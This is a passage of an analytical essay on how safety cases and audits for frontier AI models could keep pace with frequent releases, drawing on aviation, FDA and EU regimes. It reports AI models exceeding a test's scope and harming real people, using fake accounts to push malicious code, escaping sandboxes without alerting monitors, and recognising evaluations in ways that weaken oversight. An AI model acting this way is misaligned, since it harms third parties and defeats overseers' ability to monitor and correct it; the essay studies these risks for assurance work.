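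Buhl and colleagues use the same ladder and point out that developers will have to rely on the harder arguments, for which they have no established methods, just as the stakes are rising. Anthropic has already started up the ladder. Its periodic risk reports assess the danger from its models, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment. Anthropic argues there that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm it can foresee, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe, a level of assurance that would not be enough to certify an aircraft.

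Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could reserve safety cases for the newest models and switch to precise rules once a level of capability is well understood. A company building a model similar to last year's best could then follow a checklist. This would save a lot of work overall, but almost none for the leading developer, whose newest model would always need the longest safety case. If the followers are the less careful developers, as the displacement argument assumes, the lighter rules would help them catch up.

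The saving could still be worthwhile, since a mandatory checklist may be stricter than anything a careless company would do voluntarily. But the ladder can't fully answer the displacement argument, because its requirements are strictest for the leading developer.

### Limiting who can use a model

A developer can also reduce risk by giving a model to fewer people. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

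On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It kept Mythos 5, essentially the same model with fewer safeguards, for users it had chosen. The restricted release in April had given defenders about two months' head start and let Anthropic sell to some customers in the meantime.

A developer can learn less about general release from a limited release than it might expect. Suppose selected users make ten million requests without a serious incident. By the same rule as for failure-free hours, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 3.3 million. If the public then makes a billion requests a day, there could still be up to about 300 serious incidents a day. This also assumes that the public will use the model as the selected users did, which is doubtful when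 the developer chose those users because they wanted to fix software rather than attack it.

Choosing trustworthy users also doesn't help if the model itself misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, set Mythos 5 the exercise of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that protect Fable 5 were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

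AISI was about as responsible a user as Anthropic could have found. A restricted tier can therefore justify a shorter argument about misuse. But the argument about the model's own behaviour has to be at least as strong as for a public release, especially if the restricted version has fewer safeguards.

### Can a light tier grow into a heavy one?

Engineers may need orders of magnitude more confidence in a critical system than in an ordinary one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can't get that confidence by trying harder or copying the best ordinary practice, and that they need different methods of building the system and of justifying trust in it. If so, a company could pass an AAL-1 audit every year for a decade and be hardly any closer to a high-assurance safety case.

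Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a test that takes 30 hours for the weakest safety integrity level would take 34 years for the aviation target, so engineers have to rely on understanding the design. A developer that had only tested its models from the outside would not have that understanding.

Some of the work for a light assurance case carries over to a heavier one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that trust in any system requires basic quality procedures and configuration management, which means tracking each version and the evidence that belongs to it. A developer that doesn't know which version of a model its testers examined can't make even a light case. Similarly, in aviation, all 26 objectives for level D software also apply at the more demanding level A.

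A developer might also not have to assure the whole model to the highest standard if it adds a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Such a guard is appropriate when checking a result is simpler than producing it. A program that stops an AI agent from sending files outside the company is much simpler than the agent, and engineers could verify it thoroughly. But deciding whether a thousand lines of the agent's research code contain deliberate sabotage may be as hard as writing them.

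Using a second, independently developed model as a check would probably make the system safer, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody could say by how much, because the two models might fail on the same inputs.

Their objection is therefore a warning about how companies use a light tier. If a model can't do serious harm, a light audit may be enough. But a company that expects to build dangerous models in two years has to start developing the heavier methods while its current models still qualify for the lighter ones. Companies under schedule pressure would be tempted to do only what the current tier requires.

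### Models that recognise the test

Sorting models by capability depends on testing them, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

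According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those the best model AISI had tested before could solve this way. Reviewers who rely on reading a model's reasoning will therefore see less of it.

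AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, the result counts against control arguments, which depend on monitors, and against any plan to make up for a weakly assured model with a strong guard.

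A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two by examining activity inside the model. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

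Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators re-examined the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being in a test. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right before putting the newer models in a lighter tier.

If models learn to recognise the tests that sort them into tiers, the damage depends on how many of the models are dangerous. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous enough to belong in the heavy tier, and the tests identify 90% of those with no false alarms. About 1.1% of the models in the light tier will then be dangerous. If models learn to recognise the tests and the detection rate halves to 45%, that share rises to 5.8%. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Tests are therefore safest for sorting models when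 there are already other reasons to think those models are weak.

Sorting models by ability instead of behaviour is a partial remedy. A model can behave well just because it detects that someone is watching, but hiding an ability is harder when developers train the model directly on the task, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. They warn that a sufficiently advanced model might resist even this training, and that researchers don't yet understand when the method can fail.

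Regulators could also let a bad result move a model into a heavier tier, but not let a clean result alone move it into a lighter one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation.

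This would make the light tier harder to enter. An AAL-1 audit can miss abilities that take skill to bring out, so a few weeks of testing can't establish that a powerful model needs no further testing. The auditors would need something closer to AAL-2, which includes using a model's internals to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming. Tiering would therefore save the most time on models well below the danger threshold, such as the small, cheap versions that developers release alongside their flagships, and the least on the flagships.

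## Can assurance keep up by checking changes and companies instead of every model?

A new flagship model needs the longest safety case, and Anthropic has been releasing a new flagship about every eight weeks. But a developer doesn't have to start from nothing each time, because much of its security, staff and procedures will be the same as eight weeks earlier. It could check only what has changed, as aircraft makers do when they amend a certified design, though certification of those amended designs still takes three to five years. Outsiders could instead assess the whole company every few months rather than each model, or software could do some of the assurance work.

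### Approving an update before it exists

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain the software as new data arrive, but they normally need a new FDA application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, current version August 2025), a company can get a set of changes approved in advance.

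Imagine a company whose software looks at photographs of skin and flags lesions that might be cancer. It would take these steps:

1. It lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new photographs to miss fewer cancers, or accepting pictures from another make of camera. It also says how often it expects to make them, and whether the software will install them automatically.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol covering how it will collect new data, how it will retrain the software, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and tell users. It has to keep the test photographs separate from the training ones.
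3. It describes the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests deal with the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both together.
5. When the company makes a change, it checks that the change is on the list and follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company documents the change and releases it without asking the FDA again. If the new version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

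A change that isn't on the list, or that the company doesn't make the way the plan describes, may well need a new application. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it or go to court.

This spares manufacturers a new application for every planned change. But the FDA can't examine each new version before patients use it, and it doesn't intend to re-review the adequacy of those changes later. It has to trust the manufacturer to run the tests properly and report the results honestly, and the 737 MAX is a warning about relying on that trust when approving changes.

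The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version, which would be useful for frontier models too. Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of 400 dangerous tasks, and each update raises that by three percentage points. With so few tasks, a conventional statistical test against the previous version would miss the increase about three times in four. After four updates, the model would complete 22% of the tasks, possibly without any of these tests having detected an increase. A comparison with the original would almost certainly reveal the difference.

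But the FDA wants changes that are specific enough to test and that keep the device within its intended use. A frontier developer could probably meet those conditions for a routine update, such as retraining a model to stop refusing harmless chemistry questions. The protocol might require the new version to do no better than the original on tasks related to weapons. A new flagship is different because its developer wants it to do things the old one couldn't, and often discovers what they are only by testing it. The developer therefore can't list those abilities in advance or agree on pass marks for them with the regulator.

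### When is a new model similar enough to an old one?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, lets a developer make the comparison once the new model exists. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but needn't repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The developer also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Bad results can lead to a deeper assessment.

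The developer of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the developer can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores.

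METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, so the model seems like a good candidate for this treatment. But METR is an outside evaluator, and it looked at more than scores. Two models could get the same benchmark scores even if one had learned in training to cheat when unobserved. Letting a developer skip outside evaluation because the scores are similar would remove the people most likely to notice that the scores are misleading.

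The exemption makes more sense for a small, cheap model that is clearly weaker than one outsiders have already examined, because it would spare them a lot of repetitive work. It would save much less on a new flagship, which should score higher than its predecessor on at least some of the relevant tests.

The code also needs updating as AI develops. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also wanted the Commission to give developers guidance between reviews and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Verifying a developer's claim of similarity takes people with technical knowledge, even when the paperwork is short.

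### Which parts of a safety case survive retraining?

Engineers in other industries traditionally work out by hand how a change affects a safety case. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) describe this as checking whether the evidence still supports each claim, whether the argument reflects any new safety requirements, and whether its logic still holds. Because the effects aren't always obvious, the paper proposes a way to highlight some of them automatically.

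Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, tried this on a driverless factory vehicle's emergency brake, which detects obstacles with a camera. They expressed each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula so that a computer could search the safety case for anything a change had invalidated.

Carlan and colleagues brought the idea to frontier AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes a partly automated system for revising a safety case as a model and its surroundings change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer links measurements to particular claims and sets thresholds that trigger an alert. The developer also dates each piece of evidence and records which version it came from. Some claims then only need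 to be about how the new version compares with the old one.

A safety case also needs to specify when it stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends listing the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or new information about threats. The safety case should name the model version and uses it covers. Otherwise it "degrades silently" as the system changes.

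Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a real argument on which to test this approach. Its case about misalignment has eight main claims, some with several parts. Suppose the company gave Mythos 5 two more months of training on long programming tasks, then let the same staff use it for the same work. The table shows how this change would probably affect some of the claims.

| Claim in the old case | After the update |
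|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment would not have gone unnoticed | Stands, with Mythos 5 now part of that experience |
| This model's own training is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment | Reopens for the two new months |
| The alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely | Reopens completely |
| The model probably lacks strong covert capabilities | Reopens completely, because a better programmer may also be better at hiding what it does |
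| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment | Evidence about how the monitors work stands; evidence that they catch this model reopens |
| The company has considered enough kinds of threat | Stands unless the model has a new kind of ability |
| The risk that somebody deliberately made the model misaligned is low | Stands if the same controls covered the new training |

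Most of the claims that still hold are about the company, its procedures and its earlier models. The claims about whether this particular model could or would do serious harm have to be assessed again, and they probably take up most of the testing time.

Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records gives a rough estimate of how much the surviving evidence is worth. If a company had trained 20 models without severe misalignment, the next one would have a 1 in 22 chance of it. Reducing that chance to Greenblatt's 0.25% would take evidence about 19 times more likely if the new model is safe than if it isn't, and almost all of that evidence would have to come from examining the new model. The rule also assumes that the company would have noticed severe misalignment in any of the first 20, which is doubtful if misaligned models can hide it.

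More of the safety argument remains valid after retraining when the software does one narrow job. *The missing link* (2021) describes a safety case for the part of a driverless car that recognises what is around it. After retraining, engineers recheck the limits on how often it makes mistakes in particular situations, and can reuse the same test data. A computer then recalculates the limits for the argument's higher-level claims. This works because the task stays the same, and retraining a pedestrian detector won't give it unrelated abilities such as writing malware.

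*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more cautious, even about systems like these. It says changes to AI components will almost certainly need extra checks, including for unintended behaviour, although engineers may be able to reuse some evidence from the original case.

Dynamic safety cases would therefore help frontier developers mostly with bookkeeping. A developer would know within hours which claims it had to recheck after an update, whereas now it might take days or miss some. The developer would still have to answer the hardest questions about each new model from scratch, and the software might make the case look more up to date than it is. A measurement linked to a claim can stay below its alert threshold just because the model recognises the test.

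### Assessing the company every few months

Anthropic no longer ties its fullest risk assessments to individual releases. Its current policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all Anthropic models that were public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies grouping them.

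Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between regular reports in two cases. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any of those models, and Anthropic then has 30 days to publish. Anthropic decides what counts as significant in both cases, so a series of moderate improvements might not trigger an extra analysis before the next regular report.

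Anthropic has some evidence that less frequent assessments can be better ones. Its first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months because teams had been focusing on testing often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. Requiring a full safety case for every flagship model, without delaying any releases, could also lead teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

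Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, but its policy requires this only if a report both covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and another senior officer make the final deployment decision and don't have to wait for the reviewers.

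### What METR found

METR's review of the misalignment section of the August report is a good test of this approach. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

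Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low, and METR's best guess was that this was right. METR based that mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

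This is a problem for any assessment that has to last three to six months. Reassurance based on the company's monitoring might have carried over to the next few models, but limited capability is the part of the argument that each new flagship is most likely to weaken.

The review also arrived late. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported its publication on 14 August. By the time METR's review came out on 20 October, Anthropic had launched four newer models.

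METR took longer to review the section on AI that automates AI research, but had much better access to the company. It published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned about it almost four months later.

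In earlier reviews of Anthropic's work, METR took about a month to review a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and more than two months to review the automated research section of the February Risk Report (METR, 2026). The second review came out after Anthropic had launched Opus 4.7.

| Anthropic's report | Date of report | Date of METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
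| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 days |
| February Risk Report, automated research | February 2026 | 8 May | at least 69 days |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | by 14 August 2026 | 20 October | at least 67 days |
| August Risk Report, automated research | by 14 August 2026 | 5 November | at least 83 days |

These delays are counted from the date of each report because METR may have received some of them earlier or later. The reviews were still useful after newer models had come out. For example, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report in line with what the two had discussed.

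Periodic review still leaves the public relying on old evidence. The misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date the report covered. With the same lag and a report every three to six months, the latest externally reviewed evidence would be about five to six months old on average, or two to three flagship models behind. If reviewers always met Anthropic's 30-day target, the average would fall to about three and a half to five months.

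Better access may matter more than speed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed misalignment risks from the AI agents these companies used internally. METR could consider what the agents had done at work, which a test of one new model before release can't show. METR (2026) rates incidents in that work by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user had allowed, and by how deceptive it was.

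But reviewers who are given more access may be able to publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. Someone worried about a race might sympathise, but other experts have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would partly avoid this problem by reporting to the government as well as the company.

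Periodic reviews of companies avoid much repeated work, and they can catch problems in how a company operates that a test of one model would miss. But they don't require anyone outside the company to approve a release, so a dangerous model could be in use for months before a reviewer's report on it appeared.

### Faster documents and faster evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with frontier developers that assurance has to get faster. They think developers will have to update safety cases frequently, because capabilities, knowledge of the risks and people's willingness to accept those risks all keep changing. They also point out that military software projects already faced this problem, since armed forces wanted to deploy new code quickly.

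One response was ARCOS, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that paid for several projects to automate certification. Engineers stored information such as test results in a database that recorded how it related to other facts about the system, so nobody had to find it in a report and copy it out. Other tools could then use the database to build and check the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby's own project, Clarissa, also helps engineers choose and fill in standard arguments, ideally ones that an authority has already approved.

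Language models can also speed up the writing. In a US Department of Energy trial, AI produced 208 pages of reactor licensing text in a day, which would otherwise have taken four to six weeks. Critics of AI in nuclear licensing would dispute that the text was as good as an engineer's, but even if it was, the trial shows only how much faster AI can write the documents.

If writing takes up a fraction $d$ of the whole process and AI makes it $s$ times faster, the fraction of time saved is:

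$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

Four to six weeks is 20 to 30 working days, so $s$ is about 25. If writing accounts for a tenth of the total time, the whole process becomes about 10% shorter, and if it accounts for half, 48% shorter. At the trial's pace, AI could have written NuScale's 12,000-page application in about two months, but the company also had to design the reactor and produce the evidence described in the application.

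The same applies to AI developers. If an eight-week assessment consists of seven weeks of testing and one of writing, automating the writing only shortens it to just over seven. Automating the tests could save much more, and developers already run many of theirs automatically. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests that after a change, software should rerun the checks behind claims that are easy to verify, while people examine the complex claims and those with the most serious consequences. For a frontier model, that would leave people with most of the difficult work, including judging whether the model is scheming.

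Developers could use AI for some of that too, but then they would have to trust the AI. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate AI research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The August Risk Report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may well find mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence that Claude is safe.

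### What a machine-checked proof could add

A simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a developer could let an untrusted AI search for one. As AI gets better at finding proofs, this kind of evidence should become easier to produce.

Proof can also be stronger than testing because it covers every case within its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like an atomic bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough of the necessary material is much more convincing than calculating that a dangerous arrangement of fuel is very unlikely.

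For frontier AI, proof may be most useful for simple guards, such as a program that stops an agent from sending data to unapproved addresses. A proof that the program works doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it would still hold after the model was retrained or replaced by a new one. Engineers would have to redo the proof only if they changed the program or the system it runs on. But the program would not stop the agent from sending something harmful to an approved address.

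Some researchers want to go further and build "guaranteed safe" AI by combining a formal definition of safety, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the definition. Bloomfield and Rushby think this covers only three of the eight steps in safety engineering and omits, among others, hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Nobody has a formal definition of "doesn't deceive its developers", and if somebody wrote one, people would still have to decide whether it described the right danger.
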